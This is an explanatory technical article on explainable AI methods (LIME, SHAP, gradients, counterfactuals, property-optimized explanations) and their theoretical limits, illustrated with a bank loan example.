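# Explanation methods designed for specific properties or uses, and the open problems of explanations in human-AI teams

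## What explanations of AI systems are and what is asked of them

An explanation of an AI system is information a person receives about why the system produced a particular output, or how it would behave on other inputs. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops such explanations and studies their use. The term is roughly half a century old. According to the survey chapter *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), it dates from expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules, and returned with machine learning. A machine-learning model extracts its own rules from data, and in a large neural network people cannot simply read those rules. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a model small enough to read, such as a short decision tree, and with well-structured data they often lose little accuracy. Many still choose an opaque model because it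 performs better on their data or takes less work to set up, and they then need a separate method to explain its outputs.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The model takes an applicant's yearly income, existing debt, years in the current job and gender, and estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if the estimate is 0.70 or above. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year gets 0.58.

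Three people have reason to want an explanation. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation to refuse the loan. After the refusal, the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. A compliance officer, who checks the bank's decisions against the law, needs to know whether the model used a forbidden feature, in this case gender.

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) use the example of the applicant and the compliance officer in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* to argue that the best explanation depends on the task. They add that learning that the model rarely uses gender does not help someone judge this one refusal, because that person needs to know whether the model used gender here. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and a description of the whole model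 global.

### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on one output. For this applicant, it might start from 0.76, the model's average output over all applicants, and score income at −0.13, debt at −0.09, years in the job at +0.05 and gender at −0.01. Adding these scores to 0.76 gives the model's output for this applicant, 0.58. Several procedures produce such scores, and three recur throughout the literature.

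LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores, and they describe the model's behaviour only for data similar to this applicant's.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Four features have 24 possible orders, but the number grows so quickly as features are added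 that practical versions use only a sample of the orders.

Gradient methods need a model, such as a neural network, whose output has a derivative with respect to its inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed that derivative for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network and used its size as the pixel's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero wherever the output is locally flat. For example, if a few hundred pounds more or less would not change the model's output for our applicant, income gets a score near zero, even though £15,000 more would change the decision.

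The procedures rest on different assumptions, so LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same applicant even when both are faithful to the model, as Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?*

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model would have given a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as something a bank could offer without disclosing how its model works. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year but would have offered it at £45,000. The general form gives the values that led to the score and other values that would have led to a different score with everything else unchanged. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues also allow for several varied counterfactuals, since the applicant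 may be unable to make the smallest change. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A single counterfactual is of little use to the compliance officer, because the statement about £45,000 is true whether or not the model also uses gender.

Another way to explain a recommendation is to show the loan officer earlier applicants who resemble this one and whether they repaid. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes finding the training cases whose internal representations in the trained network are nearest to that of the new case and showing those, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes both this nearest-neighbour approach and an alternative that compares each new case with a set of prototypes, or typical cases. Showing a past applicant who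 defaulted is a way to justify the model's recommendation, whereas adding one who repaid leaves the judgement to the officer, which *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) calls neutral decision support. Both uses depend on the officer also finding the cases similar, and the network's measure of similarity is not guaranteed to match the officer's.

If the bank's model is a language model, the officer can also ask it for its reasons. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave its answer. It might mention that the income is low for the amount of debt and that steady employment counts in the applicant's favour. Such text is easy to read but may not match what produced the 0.58, so *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats self-explanations as unverified claims to check against SHAP.

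The evidence on how far to believe models' self-explanations is mixed. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models whether each feature in a loan data set pushes the prediction up, down or neither way. The answers agreed with the models' own SHAP values on between three and eight of the twelve numeric features, where guessing would get about four. That is a poor result, though the question was about features in general rather than any one applicant, and the SHAP values were themselves estimates. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, help observers (other language models) predict the model's answer on a slightly changed input. The explanations helped for all 18, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect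 prediction, but roughly 5% to 15% of them led every observer to the wrong prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing faithfulness tests suit self-explanations at all, partly because a model can give different answers, and different reasons, when run twice on the same input.

### What makes an explanation good, and for whom

Researchers compare explanations by their properties, which are measurable qualities of the explanation itself. One property is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes or does. The compliance officer needs faithfulness most. Gender has a score of only −0.01 in our applicant's attribution, but if the explanation left it out, the officer would clear a model that used a forbidden feature.

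Low complexity is a competing goal. An explanation is complex if it takes a lot of effort to absorb. In practice, researchers measure complexity by the explanation's length or by the number of features with nonzero scores. Two lines, on income and debt, probably serve the applicant best, and the applicant loses nothing if the explanation omits gender's small contribution. The compliance officer would prefer a forty-line explanation to one that leaves anything out.

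The applicant also needs actionability, which is the degree to which an explanation points to changes the person can make. Applicants can't change their age. A raise from £30,000 to £45,000 is possible in principle but out of reach for most people, while paying off part of a debt may be feasible. The explanation must still be accurate. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of things to change must contain no false positives, meaning that the output has to change if the applicant acts on it. The applicant can therefore tolerate omissions but not errors, and a single overall score for faithfulness may not distinguish between them.

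Robustness is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. The loan officer sees dozens of applications a week and will apply what they learn from one explanation to the next similar applicant. If debt dominates the explanation for one applicant and job tenure dominates it for another with almost the same file, the officer will draw the wrong conclusion from both. Sometimes, however, the model's output itself changes abruptly between two similar applicants. A faithful explanation then has to change too, and a robust one would hide that change.

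Smoothness is a property of a single explanation, and it is high when similar input features get similar scores. It matters most for images, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. It would matter to the loan officer if the bank also gave the model the applicant's account balance for each of the past 24 months. Scores that varied sharply from month to month would be hard to interpret, and smoothing them would make a bad half-year easier to see. But smoothing might also hide a single month that decided the outcome, which is the kind of detail the compliance officer looks for.

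Papers do not use these words consistently. Subhash and colleagues found that different papers give the same quantity different names, such as robustness, stability or fidelity. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey with more than 100 mathematical formulations of such properties, including 23 for robustness. A claim that a method is "robust" therefore means little without the formula used to define robustness.

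### General-purpose and tailored methods

A general-purpose method is offered for any model and any use. LIME and SHAP are the standard examples. Ribeiro and colleagues required LIME to treat the model as a black box so that it would work on any classifier. The bank could run SHAP once and give all three people the same bar chart.

A tailored method is designed to provide a specific property or serve a specific use. For the applicant, it might search only for changes the applicant can make. For the compliance officer, it might guarantee that the explanation omits no feature the model used. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) take a more general approach. They write each property as a quantity to minimize, let the user set a weight for each, and compute the attribution that minimizes the weighted sum. They argue that the usual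 methods also trade one property against another, but implicitly, through design choices and settings whose effect on the balance is hard to predict. Unless the model is linear, no explanation can achieve the best possible faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity all at once.

The distinction between the two kinds of method is not perfectly sharp. LIME was also designed for a specific property, faithfulness in the neighbourhood of one input. But it was offered for every purpose, from debugging a classifier to deciding whether to believe a diagnosis, and users were left to find out whether it suited theirs.

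### The loan officer and the model as a team

The loan officer mainly wants to make the right decision, rather than to understand the model, and works in what researchers call a human-AI team. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe how such a team usually works. An AI system makes a recommendation on one case, which may come with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision using the case, the recommendation and any explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, see such teams as useful when the stakes, the law or ethics rule out full automation, because they keep a person accountable.

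"Team" is a loose term for most of the human-AI systems studied in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm. Only three experiments divided sub-tasks between the person and the AI in advance.

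Such a team can err through overreliance, which is accepting AI advice that is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, insist on distinguishing these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. An officer may distrust the model but follow it anyway because the queue is long. Agreement with the model is also weak evidence of reliance, because the officer may have reached the same view unaided. Developers add explanations hoping people will catch the wrong recommendations and keep the right ones, but in experiments explanations often fail to improve decisions.

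Complementary performance, or synergy, means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. In a fictional example, a loan officer and a model each assess 100 loan applications for which the right decision is known. The model alone gets 80 right and the officer alone gets 75. The table uses fictional numbers to show three ways the officer might use the model's advice.

| How the officer uses the advice | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Team's correct decisions (of 100) |
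|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it every time | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules it often | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| Overrules it seldom, mostly with good reason | 8 | 4 | 88 |

Only the officer in the bottom row achieves complementary performance. The officer who often overrules the model gets 78 decisions right, which is better than working alone but worse than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over the unaided human "augmentation" and count it separately. That officer also catches the most model errors, 16 of 20, but still has the worst team result, because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice and each needless rejection lowers the score as much as a missed error. A bank that measured only overreliance would pick the wrong officer to imitate. If a bad loan costs far more than a refused good one, however, the number of correct decisions is the wrong measure.

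In practice, a human-AI team can be more or less accurate than its better member working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In sorting images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so giving people the final say made the results worse than using the AI alone.

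## Why one general-purpose method does not serve every use

If the bank ran LIME and a gradient method alongside SHAP, it might well get three conflicting charts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the raw scores, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

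The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Practitioners who saw such conflicts had no agreed way to settle them. In 86% of their answers, they either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

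However, the disagreements followed a pattern. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, agreed with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input and multiplies the average by the input's difference from the reference. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second.

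### Eight methods as one procedure

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explained this pattern by proving that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the complex one near an input. Call the complex model f, the input x₀ and the simple model g, which here is always linear. The method draws a random change ξ, applies it to x₀, and uses a loss ℓ to measure how far g is from f at the changed input. The explanation is the g with the smallest average loss:

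g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

The coefficients of g* are the feature scores. The methods differ only in the loss and in the neighbourhood, which is the distribution of changed inputs. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes. In the table, switching a feature off means setting it to zero.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
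| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | The input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | The input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | The input times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | The input times a random number that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
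| LIME | Random sets of features off, with more weight on copies close to the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP (the usual way to estimate SHAP) | Random sets of features off, with weights from the Shapley formula | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature off at a time | Squared error |

SmoothGrad illustrates how the proofs work. A linear model has one slope, w, for each feature. Gradient matching picks the w with the smallest average squared distance from the slopes of f at the noisy copies of the input. The mean minimizes this distance, so w is the average gradient, which is how SmoothGrad defines its score. Some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit the scheme.

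Two correct explanation methods can give different results even for a model with one feature. Let f(x) = max(0, x − 1), which is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1. At x = 0.9 the gradient is 0, yet raising x by 1 increases the output from 0 to 0.9. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in x and the second calculation measures the effect of a change of 1. A single method's result can also depend on its settings. At the same point, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives 0.02 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and 0.42 if it has a standard deviation of 0.5.

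LIME and SHAP differ in a similar way. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations before and after ages are grouped into bins. It reports that changes in SHAP's score for age correlated with changes in the model's output at 0.42 to 0.76, while for LIME the correlation was about 0.10. This difference is expected from the definitions, because a LIME score is the slope of a fitted line, and a change in the level of the output can alter the line's intercept without altering its slope. Noise may also contribute, since LIME's scores for the same input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

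Methods that switch features off can disagree for two more reasons, interactions between features and dependence between them, which Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) separate with a toy model in *GRANITE*. The model's output includes the interaction 3·X₁·X₂, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1 for the input being explained. Revealing X₁ before X₂ leaves the expected output unchanged, while revealing it after X₂ adds 3. SHAP averages the two and gives X₁ a score of 1.5. Dependence matters when a method has to fill in a hidden feature. If people with high incomes tend to have little debt, one method may use a known income to guess a hidden debt, and another may ignore the connection. The methods agree when a model has no interactions and no dependent features, so Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions where both effects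 are small and explain each region separately. For example, among inputs with X₂ = 1, all three scores for X₁ become 3.

A bank that uses only SHAP can still get conflicting rankings of feature importance when it retrains its loan model. Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, and the model may rely more on one or the other depending on the random seed used in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no importance ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each trained model, stable across retraining and free of ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features come out tied. The average also describes the whole group of models, but the applicant wants to know about the one that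 refused the loan.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each method fits one neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues proved that no single explanation fits them all when the model is too complex for g to match. Let d be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best simple model available. By their no-free-lunch theorem, if an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, then x₀ has another neighbourhood in which the largest error of g* is at least d.

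The proof uses the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* is most wrong as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on that line is therefore the largest error g* makes anywhere, which cannot be smaller than the worst error of the best simple model.

In the one-feature example, suppose x ranges from 0 to 2. The gradient at x = 0.9 gives a flat line at zero, which is exact up to x = 1 but off by 1 at x = 2. A different line would have a smaller maximum error over the whole range, but even the best one is off by 0.25 somewhere.

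The theorem is fairly weak, because the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody will ask about. It also does not apply when f is linear, since d is then zero. But it does rule out a best explanation for an unspecified purpose. Once a user specifies a neighbourhood and a loss, the best explanation is the one fitted to them.

To narrow the choice further, Han and colleagues propose checking that when the complex model is linear, its explanation returns the model's weights. With continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this check, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. With yes-or-no features, the methods to use are those that switch features off. None of the eight methods suits features that take several separate values, such as a number of dependants, so Han and colleagues recommend designing a new method for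 these.

The check favours methods that answer one kind of question. Suppose a linear loan model adds 0.01 to its estimate for each £1,000 of income. For our applicant, who earns £30,000, the gradient is 0.01 and KernelSHAP with a reference of zero gives 0.30. Han and colleagues would count 0.30 as a failure to recover the model. The applicant would need the gradient to see the effect of earning another £1,000, but a loan officer would need the 0.30 to see how much of the estimate comes from the applicant earning £30,000 rather than nothing.

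Benchmarks can also favour different explanation methods depending on how they change the input features. Han and colleagues tested how well each method identified the features that matter little to a neural network that predicts life expectancy. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

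Choosing the size of a neighbourhood also involves a trade-off. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, studied methods that fit their explanations to a limited sample of real data. Wider neighbourhoods made the fit worse, but the quality of the explanations held up better on new data. The recipient has to know what size the developer picked. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that a local approximation misleads people who do not know where it stops being accurate, and a bar chart of SHAP scores normally does not show this.

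### Complete and linear scores

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, an explanation could still work well close to the applicant, where people most need it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even there. Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties.

A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus the average output over some reference data: Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

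SHAP is complete because revealing the features one at a time, in any order, moves the expected output from the average to the model's actual output. The usual version is also linear, because in a sum of separate functions, revealing income changes the expected output by the same amount whatever else is known. Integrated Gradients is complete because the slopes it adds up along a path sum to the total change in output. It is also linear, because in a sum of separate functions, the slope for income depends only on income. Completeness and linearity can therefore coexist, although Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that they cannot. The theorem is about what SHAP's scores leave undetermined when both properties hold.

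Suppose income is the only input to the bank's model and the reference data consist of two past applicants, who earned £20,000 and £60,000. The table gives the outputs of two fictional models.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| £27,000 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| £30,000 (our applicant) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| £33,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| £60,000 (reference) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
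| **Score for income** | **−0.18** | **−0.18** |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus the reference average. For both models, this is 0.58 − 0.76 = −0.18. Yet a £3,000 raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The score can also change when the model's outputs near the applicant's income stay the same. If model A gave 1.00 at £60,000, the reference average would rise to 0.81 and the score would fall to −0.23.

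Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model's output depends only on income, every other feature scores zero and income's score is the whole difference, as in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any score.

The result is a limit on hypothesis tests. Someone uses the scores to decide whether the model behaves like A or like B near the applicant. Their lowest probability of being correct over all models that behave like A, plus their lowest over all models that behave like B, cannot exceed 1, and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The theorem requires some reference data outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to include the counterexamples. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, because they can represent functions made of straight pieces, like A and B.

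Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reveals whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on the model. In the earlier example at x = 0.9, any increase up to 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, as the gradient suggests, but a larger increase changes it.

### Tests on trained networks

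A proof about all possible models does not show that SHAP often misleads people about the models they actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, and computed attributions for 20 test examples per data set. They used the sign and size of the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output reacted strongly to the feature at all. The second question matters when someone suspects that a model uses an irrelevant detail. To get the true answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model.

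SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide. LIME's success is consistent with Han and colleagues' account, because this version of LIME used Gaussian noise, which puts it close to C-LIME and SmoothGrad in the table of eight methods.

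These experiments test a way of using SHAP scores, not whether the scores are computed correctly. A SHAP score compares the applicant with the reference data, and its definition does not make it a forecast of what a raise would do. People still read it that way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The experiments used only neural networks, so how SHAP would do on tree-based models remains open.

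### Defining the task and querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues advise developers to define the end task precisely and then, where possible, carry it out by running the model. If our applicant wants to know whether earning £33,000 would help, the bank can change the income to that figure and see what the model returns. For the compliance officer, it can change the recorded gender and run the model again. A different output proves that the model used gender for this applicant. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it did not, because gender might matter in combination with other values, and the model might use another feature that stands in for gender.

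Querying a model directly comes with guarantees if its output cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model reacts to ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray. The test runs the model on random changes to those pixels and reports a reaction only if one of them changes the output, so it never raises a false alarm. For pixel changes of 5% and output changes of at least 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs detect a real reaction more than 90% of the time.

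The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Testing one feature would take about a dozen runs, so testing ten features one at a time would take about 120, but it would miss any reaction that appears only when several features change at once.

### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility theorem depends on the user knowing little about the model. In the table of incomes, model B's estimate falls as income rises from £27,000 to £33,000. If the bank had required its model never to lower an estimate when income rises, model B would be impossible and the theorem would not apply. But then the applicant would know, without looking at a score, that a raise cannot lower the estimate. The applicant still wouldn't know how large a raise is needed, and the bank would have to run the model to find out.

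Using a simple model does not always remove the difficulty. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the score at x = 1 with the slope there. They report that the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of such models, provided the average of xⁿ over the reference data is between ½ and 1. For example, suppose a = 1 and n = 2, and that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 over the reference data. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the reference data is 0.6, so the score is −0.6, although the slope is +1.

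This range holds only if the reference data average zero, a condition missing from the printed proposition. If n = 2 and the only reference point is x = 0.8, the sign is wrong for 2% of the models, because a reference close to the input makes the score behave like a local slope. Someone who has to use SHAP or Integrated Gradients for questions about small changes may therefore do better with a nearby reference than with the average over all applicants.

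Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026, extend the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the bank's model could predict for other people, beyond what someone could infer from the model's class and the applicant's output. If the class contains decision trees of any depth, SHAP explanations are uninformative, because a deep enough tree can isolate each of the other people in a tiny region and give them any prediction without changing the applicant's SHAP scores. Gradients are uninformative if the class contains all differentiable functions, since the slope can change completely just beyond the applicant. Explaining any finite number of additional applicants does not help.

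Knowing a limit on the model's complexity reverses these results. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows the tree's maximum depth, and gradients become informative if the user knows how fast they can change. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for very complex models, because it proves that no smaller change would have altered the decision. Practical search methods rarely offer that guarantee. Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about the model's complexity or stability.

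Their standard counts an explanation as uninformative unless it rules something out with certainty. This is strict, because people can reasonably act on what is merely likely. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation that rules out very little still counts as informative, so an explanation can meet the standard without being useful.

Guarantees are also possible for a narrow task. Developers often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a data set and drop the features with the smallest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output clearly depends on a feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero for every point in the data. This can happen because SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs for those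 combinations can cancel the feature's real effect.

Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values fixes this by making those combinations count too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that, after this shuffling, a small average means the feature has little effect on the model's predictions. The proof holds for KernelSHAP no matter how well it approximates the true SHAP values. A compliance officer could use this to check whether a model makes any substantial use of gender, but it would not help an applicant decide what to change.

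## Choosing properties for a task and optimizing an explanation for them

A developer who knows what an explanation is for must still decide which properties the task requires, and then produce an explanation that has them. The second step is easier, because Property Optimized Explanations (POE), the weighted-sum method of Tadesse and colleagues, can compute the explanation once the developer has set a weight for each property. Choosing the weights requires evidence about how people use explanations, and little exists.

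### Writing each property as a formula

POE needs a loss for every property, which is a formula that equals zero when an explanation has the property perfectly and grows as the explanation falls short. Suppose the bank wants to explain its decisions on a group of applicants. Applicant n has feature values xₙ, and the model's output is f(xₙ). The gradient ∇f(xₙ) lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and the explanation wₙ lists a score for each feature.

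| Property | Loss | The loss is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (gradient matching) | Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² | Every score equals the model's slope at that input |
| Faithfulness (function matching) | Σₙ (wₙ·xₙ − f(xₙ))² | Scores times feature values add up to the output |
| Robustness (average difference) | Σₙ,ₘ Sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² | Similar applicants have the same scores |
| Robustness (maximum difference) | Σₙ maxₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² | All applicants have the same scores |
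| Smoothness | Σₙ Σᵢ,ⱼ Tᵢⱼ (wₙᵢ − wₙⱼ)² | Similar features have the same score |
| Complexity | Σₙ ‖wₙ‖₁ (the sum of the scores' absolute values) | Every score is zero |

The user supplies the similarity weights S and T. Sₙₘ is large when applicants n and m are similar, and Tᵢⱼ is large when features i and j are similar, such as the account balances of two neighbouring months.

The two formulas for faithfulness can favour different explanations. Suppose an applicant has feature values 2 and 1, and the model's output is 5. The scores (2, 1), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) all match the function perfectly, because multiplying each score by its feature value and adding the results gives 5. The choice among them then depends on the other losses, and even a small weight on complexity would favour (2.5, 0), whose scores have the smallest total. Under gradient matching, only the model's actual slopes are a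 perfect match.

The two formulas for robustness treat rare failures differently. If two nearly identical applicants get very different explanations, this barely changes the average over thousands of pairs but clearly changes the maximum for those two applicants. But the maximum formula has no similarity weights, so it also penalizes different explanations for applicants who have nothing in common.

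The number of nonzero scores is hard to minimize, so Tadesse and colleagues measure complexity by the sum of absolute values, which still sets small scores to exactly zero. Suppose income has a slope of 3 and gender a slope of 0.1, and POE minimizes the squared error of the two scores plus 0.4 times the sum of their absolute values. This moves each score from its slope toward zero by 0.2, stopping at zero, so income gets 2.8 and gender gets 0. An explanation that leaves out gender might suit a busy loan officer, but not the compliance officer.

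Under the formulas in the table, the properties conflict even for most linear models. An explanation has no complexity loss only if all its scores are zero, and when faithfulness is measured by gradient matching, such an explanation is faithful only to a model whose output never changes.

### Trading one property against another

POE resolves the conflict by minimizing a weighted sum of the losses, where W stands for the scores of all the applicants together:

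W* = argmin over W of λ₁·(faithfulness loss) + λ₂·(robustness loss) + λ₃·(smoothness loss) + λ₄·(complexity loss)

An example with two similar applicants and one feature shows what a weight does. The gradient is 3 for the first applicant and 1 for the second. If faithfulness has a weight of 1, robustness has a weight of λ, and the pair counts once, POE chooses the scores w₁ and w₂ that minimize (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)² + λ(w₁ − w₂)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ − w₂ = 2/(1 + 2λ), so a larger λ brings the scores closer together.

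| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| Growing without limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first gains in robustness reduce faithfulness very little, but later gains reduce it much more. At λ = 0.1, the robustness loss has fallen by almost a third, while the faithfulness loss is only 0.06. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 removes the remaining 0.44 of robustness loss but adds 0.92 to the faithfulness loss.

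Tadesse and colleagues describe the weights as transparent, and raising a weight never makes its own property worse. But a weight's size alone doesn't show how strongly it affects the explanation. In the example, λ = 1 shrinks the difference between the scores to a third. With 1,000 applicants and every pair counted equally, the same weight would shrink all differences to about a thousandth, and everyone would get practically the same explanation. The effect also depends on units. If the bank records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the slope for income becomes 1,000 times smaller, and a complexity penalty that previously left income in the explanation may remove it. A developer therefore has to judge the weights by the explanations they produce.

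### Explaining a batch of applicants or one at a time

If the bank wants to explain all of last month's refusals at once, which Tadesse and colleagues call the transductive setting, POE only has to find a finite table of numbers. Gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness are all sums of squares, so minimizing them is a quadratic program, a standard problem that software can solve exactly. For maximum robustness, the program adds an upper bound for each applicant, requires every difference from that applicant's scores to stay below it, and minimizes the sum of the bounds. It handles absolute values in the complexity loss with similar bounds.

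Most banks have to explain decisions as applicants arrive, which is the inductive setting. Robustness makes this difficult because each applicant's explanation should resemble the explanations for similar people, including people who have not applied yet. Those explanations should also be faithful and resemble the explanations for their own neighbours. POE therefore has to find a function E(x) that assigns an explanation to every possible applicant.

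Tadesse and colleagues solve this with Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate, usually more strongly the closer the inputs are. The regression computes the most probable function given noisy observations of an unknown function at some inputs. For POE, the unknown function is the ideal explanation and the noisy observations are the model's gradients. The most probable function must stay close to the gradients, which makes it faithful, and it cannot vary much between inputs that are close under the kernel, which makes it robust. Correlations between features produce smoothness in the same way.

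The example with gradients 3 and 1 shows that the two problems match. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, as does each score under the kernel, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between the scores then has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so it lowers the probability exactly as much as an equally large departure from a gradient. If the overall level of the scores is unknown, the most probable scores are 2.33 and 1.67, the same as for λ = 1. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.

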